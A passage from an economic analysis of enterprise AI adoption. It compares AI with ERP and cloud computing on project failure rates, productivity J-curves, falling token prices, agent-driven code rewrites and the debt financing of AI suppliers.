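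Some projects neither succeed nor end. *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston, 2026) reports that when S&P Global repeated its survey, many projects were stuck in limited use, although respondents thought most of them were delivering value. Gartner analyst Anushree Verma told ITPro that interest in moving agents and assistants into production was accelerating in 2026, but that deployments without tangible value would be hard to sustain (*The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about*, 2026). General assistants sold by the seat are the most at risk of being dropped, because their benefits are spread thinly over many employees and are harder to measure than the time a customer-complaints tool saves on each complaint.

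### Is AI's failure rate higher than ERP's?

Sorting the evidence by kind of failure shows how little of it lines up.

| Kind of failure | ERP and other business software | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Late or over budget | Panorama: about a third over budget, nearly 20% late | no comparable figure |
| Abandoned before use | Standish: 31.1% of software projects cancelled | S&P Global: 46% of trials scrapped, on average |
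| In use without measurable return | no comparable figure | *AI Rollback*: over 80% of organisations see no meaningful productivity gain |
| Harmful to the business | individual cases such as Hershey | no comparable figure |

Abandonment is the only measure with a figure in both columns, and even there the comparison is poor, because Standish counted projects that companies had already decided to carry out, while S&P Global counted trials that companies run to help them decide. The nearest ERP equivalent to an abandoned trial is a package that a buyer studied and turned down before choosing another, and nobody counts that as a failure. A company that tests three AI tools and keeps the best has abandoned two-thirds of its trials, while one that studies three ERP packages and buys the best has no abandoned projects.

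Nobody can therefore say whether AI projects fail more often than ERP projects did, but a failed AI project probably costs less. Sneider cites figures from the consultancy Pertama Partners in which abandoned AI projects ran for a median of 11 months and cost $4.2 million. A typical SAP installation in Hitt, Wu and Zhou's study took about twice as long and cost nearly four times as much, even before adjusting for inflation. Many small AI trials cost far less than $4.2 million. Lower costs make it easier for a company to try again after a failure, but also easier to give up.

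### How fast adoption can go with many failures

Suppose that each pilot succeeds one time in five and that one pilot's result has no bearing on the next. The chance that all five of a firm's pilots fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Suppose 1,000 firms each try five pilots, and each pilot independently has a 20 per cent chance of success. About 4,000 of the 5,000 pilots would fail. A reported failure rate of 80 per cent would be accurate, but about 670 of the firms would have found at least one use for AI that works.

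Failures still delay a firm that tries one idea at a time. If one attempt in five succeeds, the firm needs five attempts on average to get a success. MIT NANDA found that large companies took nine months or more to go from pilot to full use. If each attempt lasted nine months, the firm would wait nearly four years on average for a success, or less if it could spot the bad ideas early. A firm that ran five pilots at once would have a 67 per cent chance of at least one success in the first nine months.

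The calculation is too hopeful if pilots fail for a shared reason. A company with incomplete customer records may find that its sales assistant, its complaints agent and its forecasting tool all give wrong answers. Suppose half of all firms have data so poor that no pilot can succeed, while in the other half each pilot succeeds two times in five. The average is still one success in five. But the share of firms with at least one success after five pilots is now

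0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) ≈ 46%

At the extreme, four firms in five fail at everything and the fifth succeeds at everything. Running more pilots then makes no difference.

| Pilots per firm | Firms with at least one success if failures are independent (%) | If half of firms cannot succeed (%) | If four in five cannot succeed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 67 | 46 | 20 |
| 10 | 89 | 50 | 20 |

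A survey of individual pilots would find the same 80 per cent failure rate in every column.

There is some evidence of shared causes. In S&P Global's survey, 54 per cent of respondents at organisations with below-average failure rates considered data availability when choosing projects, compared with 42 per cent at those with above-average rates. In 2024, Gartner forecast that companies would abandon at least 30 per cent of generative AI projects after the proof of concept, and listed poor data quality first among the reasons (APMdigest, *30% of GenAI Projects Will Be Abandoned After Proof of Concept*).

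S&P Global's finding that 42 per cent of companies abandon most of their projects does not prove that failures cluster in badly prepared companies. If every company ran five trials and each trial independently had a 46 per cent chance of failing, 43 per cent of companies would abandon most of their trials by chance. With ten trials each, the figure would be 28 per cent, and the observed 42 per cent would then be evidence of real differences between companies. The interpretation therefore depends on how many trials a typical company runs.

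When failures share a cause, later adoption also depends on how soon firms can overcome it. In the example where half of firms have poor data, a firm that repairs its records goes from no chance of success to a 92 per cent chance of at least one success in its next five pilots. If many firms repaired their records at about the same time, or if a better model could cope with messy records, adoption could rise steeply after years of disappointing results. If each firm needed years to make the repair, a long delay would follow the same failure rate.

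## How long productivity gains took to appear

A company that repairs its records, retrains its staff and redesigns its procedures around a new system pays for this work well before it sees a return. Economists call this spending complementary investment, because the technology yields a return only when combined with it. Accountants mostly record it as a running cost, so the company at first looks less productive than it is, and later more productive than it is. Economists call this dip or stall in measured productivity, followed by a rise, the productivity J-curve.

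If enterprise AI follows a J-curve, the disappointing results of 2025 and 2026 could still be followed by large gains, and companies that cut back now may be judging AI too early. But ERP fits the curve only loosely, and studies of AI have so far covered only parts of it.

### Electric motors and computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists came to call this Solow's paradox. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David offered an explanation based on the history of the electric motor. The first factories to electrify often replaced one large steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The bigger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft,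 and use lighter, single-storey buildings. But this meant rebuilding the factory, and many owners delayed rebuilding while the old factory still worked.

Syverson (2022) notes in *The Productivity J-Curve* that more than half of American factories still had no electricity in 1919, 30 years after engineers standardised alternating-current systems. In the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit, computers made up only about 5 per cent of American businesses' equipment by value.

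These figures suggest two causes of delay. First, a technology that few firms own cannot raise national productivity much, however well it works. Second, a firm that owns the technology may have to rebuild its operations before it becomes more productive, and only this second cause produces a J-curve.

### How hidden investment distorts productivity

A hypothetical firm's ten employees produce $1 million of goods a year and earn $1 million in wages, its only cost. Two of them then spend a year redesigning the firm's procedures around a new system instead of making goods. Output falls to $800,000, but the firm gains procedures that cost $200,000 to create. The next year, all ten work in production and output reaches $1.05 million. Using the new procedures costs an assumed $50,000 a year, because they gradually go out of date and the firm could have invested the $200,000 elsewhere.

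| Year | Goods produced ($000) | New procedures created ($000) | Wages ($000) | Cost of using the procedures ($000) | Measured productivity | Productivity with everything counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Redesign | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| After | 1,050 | 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

Measured productivity, which is goods divided by wages, falls by a fifth and then settles 5 per cent above its starting level. True productivity, which counts everything, never changes, because the redesign only earned back its cost. If output had risen to $1.155 million, true productivity would have risen by 10 per cent, but the firm's accounts would have shown a gain of 15.5 per cent.

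Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson built this idea into the method that economists use to measure national productivity. The usual starting point is

Y = A × F(K, L)

where Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and machines, L is labour, and A is productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not explain. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson added a stock of hidden capital, U, which consists of things like procedures, skills and organised data. They also counted the hidden capital that firms create each year, I, as part of output, with a value of φ per unit:

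Y + φI = A* × F*(K, L, U)

A* is the corrected productivity. Let η be the share of hidden investment in total output, and let g stand for a yearly growth rate. If hidden capital grows as fast as ordinary capital, and all income that does not go to workers counts as income from ordinary capital, the correction is

g(A*) = (1 − η) × g(A) + η × [g(I) − g(K)]

Suppose, for illustration, that hidden investment is 5 per cent of total output, measured productivity grows by 1 per cent a year and ordinary capital grows by 4 per cent. If hidden investment grows by 20 per cent a year early in a boom, true productivity growth is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (20 − 4) = 1.75 per cent, so the measured figure is too low. Later, when hidden investment stops growing and firms use the capital they have built up, true growth is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (0 − 4) = 0.75 per cent, so the measured figure is too high. The error nearly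 disappears once hidden investment and ordinary capital grow at the same rate.

The error therefore depends on how fast hidden investment is growing as well as on its size. For example, each dollar firms spend on research and development is associated with about $2 of stock market value, which suggests a dollar of hidden capital. But firms have invested in R&D at a stable rate for decades, so the correction to productivity is small.

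Hidden capital does not appear in accounts, so Syverson and his co-authors inferred it from share prices. An earlier study had found that each $1 of computer hardware and software was associated with about $12 of market value, give or take $4. Syverson's team assumed $10 and repeated the calculation with $5, $3 and $2. Using $10, they estimated that American productivity in 2016 was 3.7 per cent above the official level after counting hidden capital related to hardware, and 12.4 per cent above it after counting hidden capital related to software. The understatement related to hardware had built up over almost 50 years, at an average of less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

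These estimates are reliable only if investors were paying for hidden capital. A high share price may also reflect a lack of competitors, or good managers who happen to buy more computers.

### What happened to productivity after ERP

ERP is a natural place to look for a J-curve because most of the spending was complementary investment. In the typical project that Hitt and colleagues describe, 60 per cent of the cost went on setting up the software, 16 per cent on software licences, 14 per cent on hardware and 10 per cent on training and other internal staff costs. For each dollar a company spent on licences, it therefore spent more than four on setup, training and other staff costs.

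Hitt and colleagues had SAP's own records of every R/3 licence it sold in the United States from 1986 to 1998, including the dates of purchase and of completed installation. They matched these with the published accounts of about 350 listed companies. (The average of 31 months until benefits began comes from earlier research that they cite, not from these records.)

ERP adopters were between 2.3 and 4.2 per cent more productive than other listed firms, after allowing for industry, year, capital and labour. Investors valued them about 13 per cent more highly for a given amount of assets. But better-run firms may have been more likely to buy ERP, so Hitt and colleagues also compared the adopters before, during and after installation.

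| Measure | Change during installation (%) | Further change at completion (%) | Net change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added, for given capital and labour | +3.6 | −4.7 | −1.1 |
| Output, for given capital, labour and materials | +2.4 | −1.7 | +0.7 |
| Stock market value, for given assets | +6.3 | +1.6 | +7.9 |

Value added is a firm's sales minus its materials. Neither the 3.6 per cent rise nor the 4.7 per cent fall is statistically significant by the usual test, and the net change is indistinguishable from zero. Of the changes in the table, only the net rise in market value is unlikely to be due to chance.

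The estimates show productivity rising while staff were busy with the redesign and falling once the system was running, the reverse of the dip and recovery expected in a J-curve. Hitt and colleagues suggest that companies were already using parts of the system before they declared the project finished, and that they quickly gained from changes such as holding less stock. Maintenance costs may then have reduced the gains.

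Productivity gains could also have appeared after the records stopped. Many firms had installed ERP only shortly before 1998, so the estimates for completion mostly describe the end of installation and can't show what happened two or three years later.

The rise in market value fits the J-curve better. Investors may have been paying for trained staff and redesigned procedures that had not yet raised output. But they may also have shared the enthusiasm for ERP that led companies to buy it. Hitt and colleagues removed the general rise in share prices from their estimates, but this would not remove any extra rise that occurred because companies using SAP were fashionable with investors.

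Productivity also varied with the modules a company installed. Firms that used only SAP's core modules for manufacturing, finance and information systems were no more productive than firms without SAP, while those that added human resources were about 8 per cent more productive. Hitt and colleagues thought the second group might also have modernised how they managed staff, which would be a complementary investment. But well-managed firms may also have been more likely to buy the extra module.

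### Buying a system and using it

A firm may buy software because it is already doing well, so good results alone do not show that the software works. To separate cause from effect, *Which Came First, IT or Productivity?* (Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu, 2006) used a large software supplier's sales records from 1998 to 2005. The records showed when each of 623 listed American firms bought a system and when its staff began using it.

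A company can buy an ERP system years before the full system is running. Scientific-Atlanta, which made equipment for cable networks, decided to buy one in 1992, bought it in December 1994 and had it fully running in January 1997.

Aral and colleagues found no link between buying ERP and performance, but after the systems went live, firms had about 7 per cent more sales per employee, turned over their stock about 15 per cent faster and collected payments about 10 per cent faster. This pattern makes it less likely that firms bought ERP because they were already doing well. Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu (2007) reported the same result in a later draft with 698 firms.

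But sales per employee is an incomplete measure of productivity, because it also rises when a firm pays suppliers to do work its own staff used to do. When Aral and colleagues accounted for capital, labour and materials together, going live made no measurable difference to output, and they found no gain one, two or three years later. Each estimate had a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so they could have missed a modest gain, but on average there was no steep later rise like that of a J-curve.

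That average may combine very different results. Firms that had only ERP produced about 5 per cent less than their inputs would predict, while those that also had supply chain software produced about 8 per cent more. Aral and colleagues concluded that firms that did well with ERP then bought other systems, which brought more gains. If they are right, ERP benefited only some firms, and some of the others would have remained disappointed even if they had waited longer.

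The closest match to a J-curve for ERP comes from one company. In a 2002 study, Andrew McAfee followed a high-tech manufacturer whose delivery times got worse immediately after it adopted ERP, then improved significantly within several months. He measured operations directly, so the dip was not an accounting artifact. One company is too few to tell how common this pattern was, and its delay was far shorter than the 31 months in the surveys.

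### Longer periods, and the cloud

Studies that measure returns over longer periods find larger gains. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt examined computer use in general at 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. They reported in 2003 that the gains from computers over one year were about those expected from an ordinary investment, but that the gains over five to seven years were up to five times as large. They attributed the difference to slow organisational changes that firms made alongside their computers.

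This is better evidence for a delay than anything in the ERP studies because it follows firms for longer. But it concerns computers of every kind, and the firms that kept adding computers for seven years were probably the ones that benefited from them.

Evidence on the cloud is much thinner. Wang Jin and Kristina McElheran found in 2024 that rented and owned computing had different effects on survival and productivity depending on a firm's age (cited in McElheran, Yang and colleagues, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, 2025). There is also less reason to expect a J-curve for many cloud purchases. A company that moves its email to a rented service changes little about how people work, so it needs little complementary investment and should see any saving on its next few bills. But a company that rebuilds its products around the cloud is more like an ERP buyer.

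### Early evidence on AI

The most detailed study of AI's effect on company productivity covers American manufacturers before ChatGPT. McElheran and colleagues helped the US Census Bureau write questions on AI for its 2021 survey of factories. The questions covered technologies such as machine vision and AI-enabled robots, and uses such as quality control and sales forecasting. About 23 per cent of factories used some form of AI. A second dataset tracks about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017.

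McElheran and colleagues combined the answers into an index of how much AI each factory used. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between factories) in the index was associated with 1.33 per cent lower productivity. The comparison accounted for each factory's size, age, equipment, other digital technology and management practices.

The researchers then tried to isolate the effect of AI from other differences between factories. Managers who did not name a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle used about 8 per cent more AI than those who did, and the researchers assumed that this expertise affected productivity only through AI use. On that assumption, the same increase in AI use cut productivity by about 44 per cent.

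The larger figure applies only to factories whose use of AI depended on having AI expertise, not to firms that would have adopted AI anyway. It would be wrong if factories with that expertise differed in other ways that affect output, which is hard to rule out. A 44 per cent loss would put many manufacturers out of business, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

The study gives reason to think that some of the loss was real, not just hidden investment. Factories that used more AI held more half-finished goods, which are a cost even if accountants record everything correctly. They also bought more robots and cut staff in the short term. Older factories did worse, and about half of their loss was associated with a decline in structured management, such as tracking production targets.

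Growth was stronger later. Among younger factories, those with one standard deviation more AI use had about 2 per cent higher growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. Across firms of all ages, the same difference in AI use was associated with 0.8 per cent growth in employment over four years, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5 per cent. According to MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, the strongest gains tended to go to firms that were already digitally mature.

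These growth figures describe only firms that survived. For example, if 100 equally sized firms adopt a technology, and 70 grow by 10 per cent while 30 close, a study of the survivors finds growth of 10 per cent even though the group's total output has fallen by 23 per cent. McElheran and colleagues also did not know what year each firm adopted AI, so they could not say how long the dip lasted or when the gains overtook the losses.

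Most evidence on generative AI comes from surveys of executives. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives between November 2025 and January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, increase output by 0.8 per cent and reduce employment by 0.7 per cent.

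These answers roughly fit a J-curve, with no gains now and some later, but the later gains are a forecast by people who have chosen to invest in AI. The expected gain is also modest, at just under half a percentage point a year. A simpler explanation for the lack of any effect so far is light use. The same executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If employees used it as little and worked twice as fast in those hours, they would save 1.5 hours in a 40-hour week, or under 4 per cent of their time, and the firm would gain only if they put that time to good use.

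If productivity had followed a J-curve with a large dip, many executives would have reported a fall. Most reported no change, which light use of AI explains at least as well as heavy investment in redesign does.

McKinsey's survey of May and June 2026 had more favourable results. Benaich reports that 37 per cent of respondents said AI had some positive effect on their organisation's operating profit. Nearly nine in ten of their organisations used AI, so most users had yet to see an effect on profit. The 37 per cent can be compatible with the one in ten in the other survey that reported an effect on jobs or productivity, because McKinsey's respondents work at larger organisations, and a company can increase profit by paying suppliers less without producing more per worker. Neither figure compares results with what would have happened without AI.

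For whole economies, the effect of hidden AI investment was still small in 2022. Syverson made a rough calculation for Australia, where businesses were spending about A$1.9 billion a year on AI. If each dollar went with $5 of hidden investment, the true size of the economy was about 0.4 per cent larger than the official figure:

1.9 × 5 ÷ 2,300 ≈ 0.4%

The effect on growth was smaller still. Forecasters expected AI spending to rise by 24 per cent a year. If hidden investment rose at the same rate, the missing output would grow by about 0.1 per cent of the economy each year. Spending has risen a lot since then, so the hidden part may be larger now, but only if companies are also redesigning their work, because buying tokens alone creates no hidden capital.

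### Can a J-curve excuse any disappointment?

In its early years, a technology that will eventually raise productivity looks the same as one that never will. An AI supplier can therefore explain any poor result by saying the gains are still to come, and the J-curve, in which productivity dips before it rises, makes that explanation sound scientific. Supporters of the J-curve can be proved wrong only if they say in advance what gains they expect and when.

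The model can be tested, and it has failed one test. Productivity growth slowed in most rich countries after 2004, and unmeasured investment in new technology looked like a possible explanation. For that to be right, the official figures would have had to start understating growth by more at about the same time. When Syverson and his co-authors corrected the American figures for this investment, the slowdown became slightly larger, at least up to 2018.

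The J-curve explanation for slow productivity gains can also be tested on individual companies. A J-curve requires complementary investment, so a company that has bought AI licences but spent nothing on training or redesigning its work is not in the early part of one. Companies that did invest should eventually outperform similar companies that only bought the software. If both groups perform equally badly for years, hidden investment does not explain their poor performance.

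If AI follows the earlier technologies, a company that began redesigning its work around AI in January 2025 should start to benefit around August 2027, based on the ERP average of 31 months. Its gains should be much larger by 2030 to 2032, based on the five to seven years in Brynjolfsson and Hitt's study. AI might shorten these delays, but it would be hard to argue that a company still waiting for gains in 2032 just needed more time. A fair test would also have to count the firms that gave up or closed, since leaving them out makes almost any technology look successful eventually.

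The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent by about the start of 2029. If nine in ten again report no effect then, including those at companies that have spent heavily on redesign, the J-curve will be a poor explanation for AI's results in business.

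## How closely AI resembles ERP and cloud

Companies that began redesigning their work around AI in 2025 can expect gains between 2027 and 2032 only if AI produces them on the same timetable as ERP and earlier computers. Premise 3 is the broader assumption that enterprise AI resembles ERP and cloud computing in the ways that affected how their adoption went. AI is similar to the cloud in how companies start using it, pay for it and stop using it, but closer to ERP when they rebuild a process around it. However, AI has improved faster than either did, and no ERP supplier borrowed on anything like the scale that AI suppliers have.

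Use of ERP and the cloud never clearly fell, so a close resemblance would not be enough on its own to expect a fall in AI use. The comparison can still help in judging what would make a retreat from AI more likely, deeper or shorter.

| Feature of AI | Nearer precedent | Effect on retrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of starting | Cloud | Likelier, but shorter |
| Cost of stopping | Cloud, until a company has rebuilt its work around AI | Likelier and deeper |
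| Need to redesign work | Cloud for assistants, ERP for agents that take over a process | Likelier during the redesign, less likely afterwards |
| Who decides to adopt | Cloud where staff choose, ERP where managers do | Shallower where staff choose, deeper where managers set targets |
| Improvement during adoption | Cloud, but much faster | Shorter |
| Price movements | Cloud, but much faster | Shorter |
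| Suppliers' finances | Neither | Deeper and longer |

### Starting, stopping and redesigning work

A typical SAP installation cost about $15 million, most of it spent before the company saw any benefit. A company with 10,000 employees would pay just under $2 million a year for AI if it spent as much per employee as the median AI buyer on Ramp did in October 2026, and it could start with one department. The low starting cost attracts companies that expect little from AI, and some of them will stop buying it when the results disappoint, though they can also return cheaply.

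A business can stop using AI about as easily as it can give up rented cloud capacity, and its managers have no half-finished installation to justify. Stopping gets harder once the people who used to do the work without AI have left.

An AI assistant that drafts emails requires about as little reorganisation as cloud email did, but an agent that settles insurance claims requires much more, because somebody has to decide which claims it may pay, who reviews the rest and who is responsible for mistakes. The company pays for this redesign before it sees any return, so a recession or a new chief executive can easily end the project. Once the new process works, the company has as little reason to return to the old one as ERP users had.

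Executives chose ERP, and employees had to use it. Cloud computing often started with programmers, who rented machines before their employer had a policy on it. AI has spread both ways. Staff at most of the companies MIT NANDA studied used personal AI tools for work, while Amazon and Meta pushed their employees to use AI more. Employees who use AI only to meet a manager's target will stop when the target is dropped, but those who use it because it saves time will probably continue after the company cancels its licences, if necessary on personal accounts. Payment data would then overstate the retreat.

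### Better and cheaper within a budget year

The software a company chose changed little during a typical 21-month ERP installation, but AI changes a great deal in that time. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study by Roodman and Bye (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

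At that rate, a task that costs $100 in January would cost about $8 by the end of December. Over 21 months the cost would fall almost 90-fold. A company that drops a project in spring because the model is too weak or too expensive may find that the same project works in autumn. A retreat for either reason should therefore be short.

Customers who rent AI have little reason to wait for lower prices, because they get each price cut even if they start early. They may have more reason to delay redesign work, because a company that spends a year building elaborate checks around a weak model may find them unnecessary with the next one.

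The 13-fold figure probably overstates how quickly AI gets cheaper for companies. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for market costs, and they found that the decline slows from 66 per cent a quarter when a model first reaches a score to 32 per cent two years later. Earlier estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. Businesses on Ramp paid 41 per cent less per token in early September 2026 than in March, while the benchmark trend implies a fall of about 72 per cent over two quarters. Part of the gap arises because companies buy better models as well as cheaper ones.

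Companies pay for finished work, and the evidence on its price is worse. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found no established fall in the price of a completed task, because newer models that reason at length use many more tokens. Cheaper tokens also don't reduce the cost of human checking. If handling a complaint costs $1 in tokens and $9 in an employee's time, a 13-fold fall in token prices reduces the total from $10 to about $9.08.

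Some of the price cuts may also be temporary. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, asked how much of the decline came from suppliers selling at a loss with investors' money. If that share is large, prices could rise when the money runs short.

### AI that does its own integration work

Companies spent most of an ERP project's budget on setup. Unlike ERP or the cloud, AI can do some of this kind of work itself. The best evidence for this comes from large software rewrites in 2026.

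Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside web browsers, had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains how he used Claude to translate it into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. He and Claude spent about three hours working out translation rules, which he tested on three files. He then ran up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. For each file, one copy wrote the translation and at least two others checked it for mistakes.

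The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, and replaced the old one after 11 days. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thought three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year, and that Bun would never have given them the time. The rewrite introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has since fixed.

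Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and he used a model that the public could not yet buy. But there is some outside confirmation that the result works. Willison (2026) inspected the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found convincing signs that it was already running on the Rust version of Bun.

GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agents in more than 800,000 lines of Rust. The rewrite took about 14 and a half weeks and 128 sets of changes, and GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Toub (2026), the engineer who led the work, wrote in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that GitHub could not have afforded it before agents. He wrote that it took about $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of his own time, and estimated that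 a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

GitHub, which sells Copilot, promoted the migration of the Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true only in a narrow sense, because other engineers reviewed the code and built the links to other software. He also notes that no human read all 800,000 lines.

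AI agents are unusually well suited to rewriting software. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) explains that the old program serves as a specification, so an agent can check its own work against it, although it tends to miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. Bun's engineers wanted the new program to behave like the old one, whereas a company that installs ERP wants its purchasing department to work differently and has no equivalent of Bun's million tests to check the result.

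A rewrite is also a one-off job, and Bun keeps its Rust code even if it stops buying tokens. Engineer's Codex urges companies to use agents to clear their backlogs of postponed repairs and improvements. If many do so at once, token use could rise and then fall, much as the Y2K deadline concentrated ERP purchases in a few years. That would be a retrenchment in use, but the companies would keep the improved software. The fall may never happen, because people also think of new software to build when building it gets cheaper.

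Consultancies say that AI is already changing ERP projects. McKinsey's *The end of ERP as we know it* estimates that AI could halve the effort and time these projects take. McKinsey, which advises companies on such projects, bases this estimate on its own research and early trials, not on results from finished installations. In the typical $15 million SAP project, setup cost about $9 million. Halving that would save $4.5 million, or 30 per cent of the total, and even free setup would leave $6 million to pay.

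How much time AI saves depends on which parts of a project it can speed up. Suppose a 20-month project consists of 10 months of technical work and 10 months of making decisions and training staff, done one after the other. If AI does the technical work ten times faster, the project still takes 11 months. McKinsey expects "change management" (persuading and preparing staff) to become the main constraint on ERP projects. It also reports that most large customers avoid significant experiments with AI in these projects because of the risk.

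### Data, liability and trust

An AI agent can move a million customer records overnight, but when two records give different addresses for the same customer, it may be unable to determine which is right. Much of what a company knows is not in its records. Repenning and Kieffer (2025) argue in *A case study to consider for AI adoption* that office work depends on thousands of small adjustments that employees make in emails and hallway conversations and that senior managers never see. A company has to discover these adjustments before it can hand the work to an agent.

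Liability also slows adoption. If an agent pays a false insurance claim, the insurer loses the money and has to explain the decision to its auditors, whichever model it used. McKinsey expects companies to keep their ERP systems and run agents on top of them, partly because companies want auditable records and a supplier who will support critical software.

Businesses trust AI more as they gain experience using it for a particular task. A reader commenting on Stevens wrote that AT&T has nearly 500 agent workflows in use, that every one began under human supervision, and that a workflow gets more independence only when its accuracy reaches the mid-to-high 90s per cent. Even then, an agent that handles 10,000 invoices a month with 95 per cent accuracy gets 500 wrong, and somebody has to find them.

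Better models help with all of this because they make fewer mistakes and notice more contradictions in the data. But contracts, audit rules and habits don't change each time a new model comes out. These obstacles make AI more like ERP in how long a full redesign takes. They are reasons to expect slow adoption of unsupervised agents, but not to expect companies to give up AI they already use.

### Agents at the weekend

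If agents were already doing much of companies' work without supervision, AI use should be spread fairly evenly over the week. If it were perfectly even, Sunday's share would be one-seventh, or 14.3 per cent. Stevens found that Sunday's share of token use among businesses on Ramp fell from 9.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Sunday's share of card payments, which people mostly make in the course of ordinary work, is 6.5 per cent. Stevens and Kharazian conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

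The finding is good evidence against the claim that agents working around the clock account for a fast-growing share of business AI use, but it does not show that there are few such agents. If the work that people start themselves had a Sunday share of 3 per cent, agents running evenly through the week could account for 29 per cent of all tokens, and the overall Sunday share would still be 6.3 per cent. The agents' share would be close to zero only if people's own AI use followed the same pattern as card payments.

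Sunday use may have risen even though its share of the total fell. It rose if total token use grew by more than 56 per cent between the two quarters, and Ramp's other figures suggest that the total grew by at least that much. The mix of customers may also have changed. Start-up founders who work at weekends probably adopted agents early, and ordinary companies that close at weekends would have lowered Sunday's average share as they joined.

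Another reader pointed out that work arrives on weekdays. An agent that answers every customer complaint without human help will use most of its tokens from Monday to Friday if customers mostly complain then. Ramp also can't tell from the timing of token use whether anyone checked the result. A programmer may start an agent on Tuesday morning and accept its work unread, while someone may carefully review another agent's weekend output on Monday. To find out, Ramp would need to know who started each session and who acted on its output.

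If Stevens and Kharazian are right, AI use depends on employees choosing to start an AI tool each day. Use could then fall quickly if employees lost interest, whereas an automated process keeps running until somebody switches it off.

### Suppliers that build with borrowed money

PeopleSoft could make another copy of its software for almost nothing, so it could still serve every customer who wanted it when its licence revenue halved in 1999. An AI supplier, by contrast, needs chips, electricity and data centres before it can sell more tokens. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The 2026 figure was almost 60% of Anthropic's revenue that quarter.

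Cloud suppliers also built data centres ahead of demand, but the AI expansion relies heavily on debt. The Bank of England estimates that the largest technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as leases and guarantees, exceed $4 trillion.

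The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is now more likely to spread to others. Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips. The chipmaker's sales then depend partly on its own investment. The Bank also warns that suppliers' commitments could come under strain if people expected less future revenue from AI.

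Debt magnifies the effect of a shortfall in revenue. Suppose a data-centre owner expects to earn $100 million a year after running costs and owes $70 million a year in interest and rent. If customers buy 20 per cent less than expected and earnings fall in proportion, the owner has $10 million left instead of $30 million. If they buy 30 per cent less, nothing is left for expansion. This can happen even if customers don't cut back, when AI use grows more slowly than lenders expected.

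A pause in demand could therefore reduce suppliers' ability to build, which did not happen with ERP. Lenders would ask for higher interest, suppliers would postpone data centres, and prices might level off or rise. Companies that wanted to use more AI a year later would find it scarcer and more expensive than planned, so a short pause could become a long one. Trouble could also start with lenders. The Bank notes that borrowing costs have already risen worldwide, and expects AI companies to need still more finance in 2027.

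The Bank described a risk to the financial system and did not forecast that companies would use less AI. Data centres would also still be there if their owners went bankrupt. A buyer who got one cheaply could sell computing for less than the original owner, and customers of existing models might then pay lower prices even while development of new models slowed.

### Robots, expert systems, personal computers and the internet

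ERP and the cloud are natural comparisons for AI because companies buy all three to run their businesses. But AI is also a form of automation, a tool that employees adopt on their own, and the object of an investment boom, and each description suggests different precedents. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. Every event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the data alone do not show which class to use.

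If AI follows the pattern of the robots that General Motors bought in the 1980s, the boldest buyers will lose heavily but the technology will succeed. Roger Smith, GM's chief executive, expected automation to save the company from Asian competitors. Repenning and Kieffer recount that some robots painted each other instead of the cars and others welded doors shut. They report that the automated factories struggled to match the productivity of factories run by people. Toyota tried robots on a few dangerous or tiring jobs and learned from each trial before using them more widely. Robots now do most car assembly.

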